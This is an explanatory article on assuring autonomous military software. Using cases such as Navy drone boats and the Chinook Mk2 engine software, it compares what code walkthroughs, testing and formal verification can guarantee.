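# Code walkthroughs, testing and formal verification of autonomous military software: what each can guarantee

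## What has to be assured in autonomous military software, and what would count as a guarantee?

Autonomous military software lets a weapon, vehicle or aircraft sense its surroundings, choose an action and carry it out without an operator directing each step. Before an armed force relies on such software, somebody has to show that it behaves as intended. There are three main ways to do this: people can read the code, engineers can run it and observe what it does, or a computer can check a mathematical proof that covers every run of a model of the program. People call the results of all three "guarantees", but the results differ greatly in what they rule out.

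### A patrol boat and its layers

On October 8, 2026, the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt deployed with an uncrewed vessel among its escorts. Its strike group was the first to deploy with one too large to stow on a ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). The Navy would not name the model, according to Vincent's *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (2026). Far more is public about the smaller boats on which the US Office of Naval Research has demonstrated CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing), a system that originated at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

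The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) describes how several autonomous boats patrolled a large stretch of open water in the lower Chesapeake Bay in October 2016. When an unknown vessel entered the area, the boats' software chose one of them to approach it. That boat closed in, classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious, and signalled to others, which helped track and trail it while the rest kept patrolling. A person supervised remotely and received status reports. According to JPL's *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016*, nobody had to assign the tasks because the software identified them from a constantly updated model of its surroundings.

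Robot engineers usually split such software into layers according to how fast each must respond. A reflex layer at the bottom turns a sensor reading almost at once into a command to the rudder or engine. A deliberative layer at the top makes plans and keeps track of position, and a supervisory layer between them translates plans into commands and oversees the reflexes. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, found this arrangement in most robots of their day. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a planner compares possible futures, and that the surroundings may change during a long cycle of perceiving and planning. Reflexes are quick but look ahead little or not at all, so a boat in a busy harbour needs both reflexes and planning.

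CARACaS follows the same idea with somewhat different divisions. In October 2008 NASA's magazine Tech Briefs described three coupled parts: a behaviour engine, a planning engine and a perception engine, the last two sharing a model of the world. The behaviour engine runs several behaviours at once, each of which recommends an action, and combines their recommendations into one set of commands, a compromise that the designers call "good enough". The planning engine uses the mission goals and the boat's current condition to generate a list of activities that meets as many goals as possible within the operating rules and resource limits. When conditions change, it repairs the existing plan, which takes much less computing than making a new one. It classifies the conflicts, such as two activities that together need more power than the boat has, and resolves them one by one.

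Programmers wrote most of this as explicit instructions, including the procedures for combining behaviours and repairing plans, and the motion planning that has to obey COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. But who gives way at sea depends partly on the type of the other vessel, which CARACaS identifies from images using machine learning, as JPL's *Autonomy and Perception for Uncrewed Sea Surface Vehicles* describes. The written rule therefore depends on a learned classifier. Even if the programmers coded the rule perfectly, the boat will still turn the wrong way if the classifier labels a working trawler as a motor yacht. The plans are neither written by programmers nor learned. The software composes them at sea, so someone who reads the code beforehand can see the procedure for making plans but not the plans themselves.

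Tech Briefs also claims that composing the system's behaviours with process algebra, a mathematical notation for programs that run at the same time, produces "a formally correct kernel of behaviors that guarantee predictable performance". Assessing that claim requires knowing what standard of correctness was used and under what conditions the performance is predictable.

### Specification, verification and validation

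Software can only be correct relative to a specification, which is a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Verification checks that the software meets the specification. Validation checks that the specification and the finished product are what users need in real conditions. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* takes its definitions from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It points out that what software "is intended to do" is an informal notion and must partly remain so. Engineers capture as much of the intention as they can in written requirements, but comparing code with those requirements cannot recover anything they left out.

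Suppose the specification for a patrol boat reads "never pass within 50 metres of a detected vessel". Verification means checking whether the code keeps that distance. Validation means checking whether 50 metres is enough in a heavy sea, and what happens when the radar misses a low wooden boat. Because the rule covers only detected vessels, software could meet it in every run and still hit the wooden boat.

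Many specifications therefore state which properties the system assumes and which it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call this the assumption/guarantee style. For example, if the radar reports every vessel above a given size within two seconds, the boat will keep its distance. The guarantee is explicitly conditional, so people can see that it depends on the radar detecting wooden boats. Some aims are hard to put in this form, such as Farrell and colleagues' example of letting people pass "when culturally appropriate". The difference between a suspicious vessel and a harmless one looks no easier to define.

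### The three methods

In a code walkthrough, people follow the source code step by step to find faults. An inspection is the formal version, with assigned roles, checklists, a set reading pace and a record of the faults. Neither requires running the program.

Testing means running the software in a simulator, on a test bench or at sea, and comparing its behavior with the specification. Engineers may choose test cases to provoke failures, or draw them at random to resemble real use. Coverage measures how much of the code, the inputs or their combinations the tests have exercised.

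Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program or a model of it meets a specification in every case the model allows. The proof analyses the program without running it, which is how *AI for software engineering* (2025) distinguishes it from a test. One form, model checking, automatically searches all the states a model can reach, where a state is the values of all the data the software stores at one moment. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists less ambitious uses of the same mathematics, including checking, before the system is built, that all its requirements can be true together.

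### Three things called a guarantee

One possible guarantee is **a statement true of every run of a model**, such as "In no reachable state does the boat accelerate while the stop command is active." A single counterexample refutes such a statement. In *What Is Assurance*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that examining software without running it can support a claim about all its executions, such as correctness, but not a claim about how many of them fail. He adds that the specifications behind a claim of correctness may be flawed.

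Formal verification can offer this guarantee. Testing can do so only for programs small enough to try in full. A function with one 16-bit input has 65,536 cases, which a computer can run in moments. A function with two 64-bit inputs has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take about 10²² years at a billion tests a second. Readers in a walkthrough do reason about all runs of the code, but nothing checks that they have thought of every one. The claim for CARACaS is for this kind of guarantee, because it concerns all combinations of behaviours that the algebra describes. It does not cover the classifier's mistakes or include an estimate of how often a boat will fail in a harbour.

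Nobody can rule out failures of a whole system with certainty, because its environment is uncertain. Rushby notes in *What Is S/W Assurance* that engineers therefore state the top-level claims for critical systems as quantities, such as a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour for an aircraft's flight control. A complete claim of this kind must state the failure rate, the level of confidence and the operating conditions, meaning the environments, inputs and opponents the software will meet in use.

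Testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below some bound, provided the tests resemble use. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About 30,000 runs without a failure then give 95% confidence that *p* is no more than 1 in 10,000. This calculation depends on the runs being independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that they are, and finds that the doubt eventually undermines confidence in the bound even though no test has failed. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that statistical testing covers too little of the state space to provide any confidence in correctness. That is right about correctness, but a bounded failure rate is a weaker claim, and a sample can support it just as an opinion poll can support an estimate without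 asking everybody.

Some methods reduce the number of faults in software without putting a bound on how many remain. If a team finds thirty faults in a code walkthrough and repairs them without introducing new ones, the software has thirty fewer faults, but nobody knows how many are left. The same is true of testing when engineers choose cases to break the program, because those cases do not represent how the software will be used and so cannot establish its failure rate in use. A model checker that finds a violation likewise helps engineers remove one fault.

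The improvement is real, but its value depends on which faults remain. One fault in code that runs every second can matter more than a hundred in code that never runs. Larger programs are also harder to assure by reading. *AI for software engineering* recalls a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that if each of *N* modules is correct with probability *p*, all of them are correct with probability *p*ᴺ, assuming independence. If each of 5,000 modules has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 0.7%.

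Regulators nevertheless lean on activities that remove faults and expect low failure rates in return. DO-178C, the civil aviation standard for airborne software, sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical class. How does meeting them translate into a number? Only indirectly, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014): the work gives confidence that faults are rare, and from this people infer that failures will be rare too. One can write the inference down. Software without faults does not fail, so

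P(failure) = P(software has a fault) × P(failure, given a fault).

Rushby, building on an idea of Bev Littlewood's, connects proof with reliability through the possibility that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in operation, however long it runs. Zhao, in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, argues that simple enough software can be perfect but that nobody can be certain of it. If an assessor puts the chance that the software is imperfect at 1%, and the chance that it fails if imperfect at 1 in 1,000, multiplying them gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. The multiplication is sound, but the 1% is the weak point because it is somebody's judgement of how much a proof or an inspection was worth rather than a measurement.

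### What makes the military case hard

Assurance remains an unresolved problem for autonomous systems in general, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. A failure rate estimated from tests holds only while the mix of inputs stays roughly the same as in the tests, and in military use an enemy has every reason to change that mix. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) lists hacking and "enemy behavioral manipulation" among the possible causes of failure, alongside ordinary software errors. A situation that arises once in 10,000 encounters with harbour traffic may arise every time once an enemy discovers it. A formal proof is less vulnerable to this because it covers every input, however often each one occurs. But it holds only if its assumptions do, and jamming a radar can break the assumption that the radar reports every vessel.

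Developers cannot fully rehearse the conditions in which autonomous military software will operate. According to JPL's *Autonomous Perception and Hazard Avoidance for Navy USVs*, the planning software for Navy boats has to cope with towed sensor arrays, damaged or failing equipment and broken contact with the operator. Engineers can stage each of these conditions, but not all of them together against an enemy whose tactics they have not yet seen. Civilian developers often avoid this problem by restricting where a system operates. For example, one of the robots that Farrell and colleagues discuss maintains a fenced solar farm. A navy cannot restrict access to a contested strait in the same way.

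Autonomous military software also changes, and evidence about it goes out of date with each update. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* presents mission autonomy for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, as "software sold separately", which the service can update easily. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reports that on one of these jets, the YFQ-42A, the flight autonomy software is separate from the mission software. This makes good sense as procurement, but it means that assurance work has to be repeated. Strictly, 30,000 clean runs of last month's version are evidence only about that version, and a proof or a walkthrough covers new code only after someone has redone the parts that the change affects.

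Separately supplied software also has to work with the machine it controls. A Reuters investigation, published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), describes a Navy test off California in July 2025 in which one drone boat stalled. While officials rushed to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled one from the side and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. An anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed both events on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment, so this explanation relies on that one account.

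People were watching in California but could not prevent the crash. Scharre treats the delay before someone can intervene as a central part of the risk. He distinguishes semi-autonomous systems, which stop and wait for approval, supervised systems, which carry on unless a person halts them, and fully autonomous systems, where nobody can step in quickly enough. The damage a system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs wrongly before someone corrects it. The Chesapeake boats were supervised, but a supervised boat that carries on after losing its radio link is fully autonomous until the link returns.

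Finally, the harm may be permanent and may come all at once. In Scharre's extreme case, a weapon keeps engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type, which share the fault, do the same. A failure rate per boat doesn't show whether failures will happen separately or together. If each of 100 boats has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a mission, the average number of failures is the same either way. If the boats fail independently, about one fleet mission in 100 includes a single failure. If one shared trigger makes them all fail, the whole fleet fails on one mission in 10,000 and no boat fails on the others.

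## What does a code walkthrough find, and what does it miss?

Code walkthroughs are the oldest of the three methods and the easiest to start, since they need only the source code and people who understand it. They also vary more between teams than testing or formal verification does. On one team, the author talks through a file in an hour, while another team spends weeks on the same amount of code.

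### From walkthrough to inspection

The person who wrote the code usually plans the walkthrough. Colleagues read the code beforehand, then meet to choose an input and trace the program by hand, keeping track of each variable as the computer would. Suppose they are reading the routine that keeps a patrol boat 50 metres from other vessels. Someone proposes a vessel 60 metres away and closing, and they trace the steps until the rudder command changes. Someone else asks what the radar routine returns when it has no reading. If it returns zero, the steering routine will treat that as a real distance and swerve the boat away from a vessel that does not exist, even though each routine looks fine by itself.

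People at a walkthrough may also debate other designs and explain the code to newcomers. Michael Fagan of IBM thought that a team works best with one objective at a time, and that the results of walkthroughs varied widely because people ran them differently. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), he set out a stricter procedure called an inspection.

A code inspection begins once the program compiles cleanly for the first time. Four people take part: the designer, the programmer, a tester, and a moderator who runs the process and ideally comes from an unrelated project. Each prepares alone, reading operating-system code at about 125 lines an hour alongside the design documents, a list of the most common recent errors, and a checklist of clues for finding errors. The checklist includes checking whether the code tests for ON where it should test for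 OFF, whether each branch leads to the right place, and whether a call to another module passes every value that the module needs.

At the meeting a reader, usually the programmer, paraphrases the code aloud at about 150 lines an hour, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The group discusses each problem raised only until they recognise an error, and is not supposed to look for a solution. The moderator logs the error's type and severity, and whether something is missing, wrong or superfluous. Sessions last no more than two hours, because people start to miss errors after that, and a team can hold two a day.

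The moderator reports the findings within a day, the programmer makes the repairs, and the moderator confirms that every listed issue has been resolved. If the repairs touched more than 5% of the material, the team reinspects all of it. Fagan insisted that managers never use the fault log to appraise programmers. He does not explain why, but people who expect to be penalized for each logged error will soon log fewer.

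In an IBM study that Fagan reported, later testing found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in inspected code than in code that had been through a walkthrough. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-line business program found 38 errors per thousand lines. Unit testing found another eight per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so Fagan credits the inspections with finding 82% of the errors. That percentage excludes any errors that nobody found, and Fagan warned that IBM's results would not represent every situation.

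### The labour of reading a million lines

At Fagan's pace, each participant would spend 8,000 hours preparing to review a million lines of code and nearly 6,700 hours discussing them. For a team of four, that is about 58,700 person-hours before any repairs. Fagan estimates that the whole process, including repairs and follow-up, takes 90 to 100 person-hours, evidently for each thousand lines. A million lines would then take 90,000 to 100,000 person-hours, or 50 to 56 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year.

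Each team can meet for at most four hours a day, which covers 600 lines. At that rate, one team would need 1,667 working days, or about seven and a half years. Eight teams splitting the code could finish in a year.

The Aetna programmers worked four to six times faster. At their pace, preparation and meetings for a million lines would take about 13,000 person-hours. Software that has to steer a boat on time, on particular hardware, is probably more like the operating-system code that produced the slower figures than like an insurance program.

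These figures also cover only one reading, and each update requires rereading whatever it affects. Few organisations have enough readers to do that for everything, so they must choose what to reread. Fagan suggested ranking modules by errors per thousand lines and going back to the worst. This is a sensible use of scarce readers, though it sends them back to modules where people have already found errors.

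### What the controlled experiments found

Measuring what readers miss requires a program whose faults are already known. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) gave 59 experienced professionals a program of 63 statements that arranges text into lines and contained 15 known faults. Sixteen people tested it using only the specification, and another 16 used both the specification and the source code. The remaining 27 worked in teams of three, whose members read the code separately and then met for up to 90 minutes.

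The three approaches were about equally effective, and people found only about a third of the faults on average. Reading took the most time per fault. The testers mostly tried ordinary inputs and often failed to notice when the output was wrong. Myers got the best results, for both faults found and effort, by pooling the findings of pairs of people who had tested the program independently.

Basili and Selby (1985; journal version 1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a larger experiment with 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, and 42 students in two groups. Everyone used three methods, each on a different program, so that an able participant or an easy program would not favour one method. The professionals' programs had 169 lines with nine faults, 147 lines with seven, and 365 lines with twelve.

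One method was code reading by stepwise abstraction. Each reader, working alone, worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these descriptions into one for the whole program, and compared that with the specification. This is more rigorous than an ordinary walkthrough. In functional testing, people derived test cases from the specification, concentrating on the boundaries between kinds of input. In structural testing, they wrote tests to execute every statement in the code, and saw the specification only afterwards, to judge the output.

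The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults an hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. Among the students, reading and functional testing tied in one group, and the three methods did not differ significantly in the other.

Reading was best at finding interface faults, in which one part of a program relies on a wrong assumption about something outside it. Readers found just under half of these, functional testers 31% and structural testers 25%. For example, the largest program, which maintained a list of publications, treated the key "ZZZ" as the end of its input, although a record could legitimately have that key. It therefore ignored any such record and every record after it. A reader sees "ZZZ" in the code and can ask whether a record might have that key, whereas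 a tester has to think of typing it.

Functional testing was better than code reading at finding control faults, in which the program takes the wrong path. Testers found about two thirds of these faults, and readers found 43%. One such fault left repeated spaces in the formatted text, which anyone could see by running the program on a line with two spaces in a row.

Code readers and functional testers each found more than half of the faults in which the programmer had left something out. Structural testers found 39%, as expected, since tests that execute every statement cannot exercise code that was never written. According to *Persistent Software Errors*, omitted logic accounts for most of the longest-surviving errors in large systems, and peer review is among the most helpful remedies.

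Results varied more between individuals than between methods. Professionals found from zero to eight faults in one program, and their years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number found. On average, they believed they had found 75% of the faults when they had found about half. Code readers judged their own success best, with their estimates correlating 0.79 with their results, while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to what they had found. The professionals still preferred functional testing afterwards because they felt it worked best.

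Changing the meeting procedure may not even out these differences. In an industrial experiment, Adam Porter, Harvey Siy and their co-workers varied the size of inspection teams and the number and order of sessions, and found no significant effect on the rate at which teams detected faults. Some combinations made the inspections take much longer. Much of the variation remained unexplained, so Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) went back to the data in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*. The choice of readers and the code they happen to receive seem to matter more than the number of readers.

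Experiments disagree on whether code reading finds more faults than testing. NASA's summary of the experiment with professionals, *A comparison of software verification techniques* (1985), reports that code reading detected the most faults at the lowest cost. But an earlier experiment by William Hetzel found reading inferior to testing, and Myers found no difference. *Applying meta analytical procedures to software engineering experiments* combined a series of such experiments and found the results too varied to support a single reliable conclusion. A safer conclusion is that people using any one of these methods missed a large share of the faults, even in very small programs, and that different methods tended to miss different faults, which is a good reason to use more than one. Across all their groups, Basili and Selby's readers and functional testers missed about 45% on average, while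 Myers's participants missed about two thirds.

The programs were small enough for one person to understand completely in an afternoon, and the professionals' three programs had many faults, about 41 per thousand lines. Experiments like these can compare methods and measure how much people differ, but a navy cannot use them to estimate what share of the faults its readers will catch in a million lines, where a wrong assumption may connect two modules that different companies wrote in different years. Basili and Selby did not claim that their results would carry over directly. Readers would probably do worse on the larger program, but nobody can repeat the experiment there, because nobody has a complete list of its faults.

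The experiments may also underestimate the value of code reading. The listings had no comments, which made them harder to read. Participants also had to accept the supplied specifications as correct, so a reader who noticed a foolish requirement would have received no credit for it.

### The Chinook engine software

Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* describes how Britain's Ministry of Defence contracted a software company, EDS, in the early 1990s to examine the engine control code of the Chinook Mk2, a Royal Air Force (RAF) transport helicopter. A computer called Fadec (full authority digital engine control) regulated the fuel to the helicopter's two engines. Its software had 16,254 lines, divided between a primary lane and a backup that took over if the primary detected a fault.

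About a year before the fatal Chinook crash of June 1994, EDS abandoned the assessment because it had found hundreds of anomalies, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash*. By the figures usually quoted, EDS had then examined 17.4% of the primary lane and 19% of the backup, and had logged 485 anomalies, 249 of them in the two most serious categories. That is roughly one anomaly for every six lines. An anomaly is a discrepancy that needs explaining, and many turn out to be harmless. About 150 of these concerned documentation, such as missing links between code and requirements.

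At Fagan's pace, a team could have discussed the whole program in about 108 hours of meetings, so the obstacle was the poor quality of the code rather than its length. EDS reported that in well-written code each serious anomaly causes concern, but that when there are hundreds, "the threshold of what is acceptable tends to be diminished". EDS worried that the ministry and the RAF would overlook the importance of individual flaws because there were so many.

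Running the program could hardly have revealed one of the findings. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) reports that the backup lane used a byte address to refer to memory where EDS expected a word address, and that the code worked only because of an undocumented feature of its Intel processor. An internal ministry report called the flaw "positively dangerous". Hawker Siddeley, which had written the software, assured EDS that the code behaved correctly. It may well have done so in every test on that processor, but EDS worried about what would happen if the chip changed.

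The ministry's aircraft test establishment at Boscombe Down recommended rewriting the software and refused to endorse the helicopter as airworthy. The ministry overruled it, and later told Parliament that Boscombe Down's job was only to advise. In the months before the crash, an engine twice cut out when the Fadec went into backup mode. On a third occasion, the engines surged during a pre-flight check and damaged the helicopter. The Fadec detected no fault in any of the three incidents. The RAF responded by telling pilots not to switch to the backup in flight.

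On June 1, 1994, the trials flights stopped because of concern about the Fadec. The next day Chinook ZD576, which was in operational service, crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing everyone on board. Nobody has established that software caused the crash, and the ministry maintained that the Fadec could not have played a part. Two air marshals found the dead pilots grossly negligent, but the government set that verdict aside in 2011. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had earlier found "clear grounds for doubt" about the cause and noted that the technical data from the wreckage was incomplete.

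The Register (2010) disagreed, arguing that the leaked documents showed only that Boscombe Down did not think anyone had proven the software safe. It added that later service had shown the system to be safe, possibly because of subsequent changes. A minister told Parliament that nine such changes were made in 1994, after the crash, including one designed to prevent an engine from shutting down (Hansard, 2001).

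The Register has a point about the documents, since a list of 485 anomalies does not give the chance that an engine will fail on the next flight. But the lack of a proof of safety is itself a reason not to fly an aircraft that carries passengers, and the review had found plenty of evidence that the code, as it stood, could not support such a proof. The ministry chose not to follow the reviewers' good advice.

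### Reading code that AI has written

The speed at which people could write code used to limit how much others had to review. AI coding tools have removed that limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the program. The share that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

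After ten months, output per developer had nearly doubled, and so had the number of pull requests per reviewer. Automated tools soon reviewed more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Such an approval counts as a review in the records, but it is no evidence that anyone followed the code step by step.

Code quality did not visibly suffer, as the rates at which developers reversed changes or repaired them afterwards stayed flat. Human review may have been catching little that mattered, or the automated reviewers may have caught those faults instead. It is also possible that faults got through and have not yet been discovered. An online business's customers use its software all day, so it will hear about most serious faults before long. But a navy may not meet the conditions that trigger a fault until it is at war, so it would be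 unwise to take much comfort from these flat rates.

Other figures suggest how quickly the amount of code to review can grow. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the company Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average request was 154% larger. If the two averages can be multiplied, these teams produced about five times as much changed code. Review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%.

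Reviewers who cannot read everything may concentrate on design and intent. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. A majority also spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

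Some interviewees welcomed this, because AI tools had removed the small faults and left them free to think about design. Others had little choice, because they faced more and larger changes from authors who took less responsibility for code they had not written themselves. This last problem especially weakens walkthroughs. Fagan's reader is usually the programmer, who paraphrases the code aloud and can explain why it is written that way, but an author who has only prompted a model may not know.

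Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI reviewers improved both quality and speed, but those who used them reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. Organisations disagree on whether people should review code. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review it, while the Debian project, which maintains a widely used operating system, requires human review of every change.

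AI tools have also found faults that human readers had missed for years. In November 2024, Google reported that running tests written by a language model had exposed a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that secures much of the internet's traffic. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, although OpenSSL is one of the most closely read programs, with public source code that security specialists have studied for years. Testing exposed this flaw, but AI tools can also review code by reading it, and unlike human reviewers they do not tire after two hours.

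This removes most of the labour calculated for a million lines, but it does not prove the code correct. An AI reviewer that reports no faults may have missed some, as a human reviewer might, and its report does not establish that it considered every case. Using the same model to write and review the code is also a concern, because a model that misunderstood a requirement while writing may well misunderstand it again while reviewing. Myers's best results came from people who worked independently.

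### What a clean walkthrough is worth

Some faults are visible only to somebody who knows what the software is for. Tests and proofs based on the patrol boat's 50-metre rule will not show that the rule fails to account for the wooden boat that the radar misses, but a reader who has worked in a harbour might notice. Readers can find missing requirements, code that does what its author intended when the intention was wrong, and programs too muddled for anyone to maintain safely. EDS's complaint about the Chinook code was mostly of this last kind. No tool can check a program against an intention that nobody has written down, although a capable AI reviewer can guess at the intention.

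Suppose a team reads the code and finds nothing. If readers catch each fault with probability *e*, independently of the others, they miss all *n* faults in a program with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For five faults, that is about 3% if *e* = 0.5, but 59% if the faults are of a kind that readers catch only one time in ten. To judge how strongly a clean result suggests that the code has no faults, one needs to know *e* for the faults that nobody has found.

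Fagan estimated how many errors remain after an inspection from the share that inspections usually catch. If they usually catch half and this one caught ten, about ten are left. This helps in deciding which module to inspect again, but when an inspection finds nothing, the estimate is zero however carefully the team worked. The inspection records help distinguish careful work from careless work. A log showing that four people prepared for eight hours and covered 150 lines an hour deserves more trust than one showing a thousand lines approved in a morning. But the log is only evidence of effort, and it doesn't put an upper limit on the number of faults, let alone on how often the software will fail.

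Readers also miss faults because they follow one case at a time, usually with one thing going wrong in it, and cannot try every order in which programs running side by side might take their steps. More reading of the same kind will not fix this. Computer Weekly's *The Chinook accident in 1989* describes a ground test at Boeing's flight test facility in which the Fadec could not handle losing both engine-speed sensors. One sensor was already registering a problem when engineers disconnected the signal from the other as part of the test. According to minutes of a later meeting, earlier testing and design review had missed the danger because the people assessing possible faults had not considered combinations of failures unless a common cause could link them.

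## Why can correct instructions combine into behaviour nobody predicted?

The people who assessed the Chinook's engine computer considered failures one at a time, and so missed a dangerous pair. More generally, in a 2008 report on military robots for the Office of Naval Research, Lin and colleagues called it a common misconception that robots will do only what people have programmed them to do. Teams now write programs with millions of lines, and nobody on the team knows the entire program, so "no individual can predict the effect of a given command with absolute certainty". Parts of a large program may interact in ways that nobody expected or tested.

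Later in the report, they doubt that anybody can certify a robot as free of errors. Tests take place in more orderly surroundings than a battlefield, where designers cannot anticipate everything that might happen, and the robot's program may have millions of lines. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which has over 20 million lines of code. Studies put the industry average at 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, and rigorous testing has in some cases cut that to 0.1 to 0.5. Even at 0.1 errors per thousand lines, the F-35 would have 2,000 errors.

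Most of those are ordinary errors, where somebody wrote a wrong line. The claim about interactions is more troubling, because a program can misbehave even when every line does what its author intended. This can happen in a program small enough to describe in three sentences.

### A boat under tow

Suppose programmers give an uncrewed boat these rules:

- If the radio link fails, store the current speed and stop the engine.
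- When the link returns, go back to the stored speed.
- If the boat is stopped, accept a tow line.

The operator's console also refuses any speed order while a tow line is attached. Each rule has a good reason. A boat that nobody can reach should not keep going. Radio links often drop out for a few seconds, and an operator should not have to repeat an order each time. A boat that has stopped is safe to approach with a line. Now four things happen in turn.

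| Event | Radio link | Engine | Stored speed | Tow line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | up | off | none | no |
| Operator sets 10 knots | up | 10 knots | none | no |
| Link fails | down | off | 10 knots | no |
| Another vessel attaches a tow line | down | off | 10 knots | yes |
| Link returns | up | 10 knots | none | yes |

The boat is now under power while tied to the vessel towing it. Somebody reading the three rules one by one would pass them all. The problem is that "stopped" has two meanings. Whoever wrote the towing rule assumed a stopped boat would stay still until an operator ordered otherwise. After a link failure, a stopped boat is only waiting for the radio link to return. Both meanings are reasonable in context, but the code does not record that they differ.

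A careful reader might still catch this, but only by considering these four events in this order. If each event happens once, there are 24 possible orders, and only this one ends with the engine running under tow. This count assumes that an event has no effect when the rules don't allow it.

A model checker can find a dangerous sequence of events that nobody has thought of. The boat model has 16 possible states, because it has four variables with two values each: link up or down, engine on or off, speed stored or not, and tow line attached or not. The property to check is that the engine is never on while a tow line is attached. Starting from a stopped boat with a working link, the checker tries every event in every state it reaches. It finds three new states after one event, two more after two events, and one more after three. After four events it finds the state in which the engine runs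 under tow, and it prints the sequence that led there. Further events lead only to states already found, so the model has eight reachable states, one of which violates the property.

An easy repair is to have the software erase the stored speed whenever the boat accepts a tow. The search then ends after six states without finding a violation, which proves that the repaired model has none.

### How fast the possibilities multiply

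The repaired model treats each rule as a single step. On a real computer, programs running at the same time take turns, and one may pause halfway through a rule while another runs. The towing rule has at least two steps. It checks that the engine is off, then records the tow line and erases the stored speed. If the link returns between these steps, the software restores the speed, and the towing rule then continues as though the engine were still off. Despite the repair, the boat is again under power while on a tow line.

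Correct instructions can combine into behaviour nobody predicted because the steps of programs running at the same time can interleave, or occur in different orders relative to each other. Two programs of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Three can interleave in about 5.6 × 10¹² ways, which a computer checking a billion a second would get through in about an hour and a half. Four can interleave in about 4.7 × 10²¹ ways, which would take the same computer around 150,000 years.

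Other counts grow just as quickly. If any of 10 events can happen at each moment, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 events. Checking them all at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. A boat with 30 components, each with 12 possible states, has about 2 × 10³² combinations of states.

The task is easier for a model checker than these figures suggest, because many sequences lead to the same state. The invented boat has four events, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹² sequences of 20 events, but each ends in one of eight states. Two 10-step programs have 184,756 interleavings but only 121 pairs of positions, since each program can have completed from 0 to 10 steps. The values of shared data increase the number of states, sometimes enormously, but a model checker still avoids a great deal of work by not searching again from states it has already visited.

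A bridge can carry infinitely many different loads, yet engineers are confident about it after testing a few. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained why programmers cannot do the same. Within its operating range, a bridge or an analogue circuit behaves continuously, so a small change in input produces only a small change in output. Computer hardware has a vast number of states, but engineers build most of it from many copies of small circuits that they can test completely. Software is neither continuous nor repetitive in this way. For example, the invented boat safely refuses the line if its link returns just before the tow boat arrives, but drives off with the line attached if the link returns just afterwards.

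*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found something similar in simulated tests of Apollo, a self-driving system. Failures rarely came from a single extreme factor, such as very little time before a collision. In one scenario, the car failed when the other vehicle was more than 150 metres away and nearly 25 minutes from hitting it, provided their relative speed was modest. A tester who looked only for close calls would have missed these cases. This is one reason testers also have methods for covering combinations of ordinary values.

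### Memory and size

People who call complex software unpredictable may mean that nobody can hold enough of it in mind to predict what it will do, that a computer cannot test every case, that no general method of prediction can exist, or that the prediction leaves out something in the world. These are separate obstacles, and a method that helps with one may not help with another.

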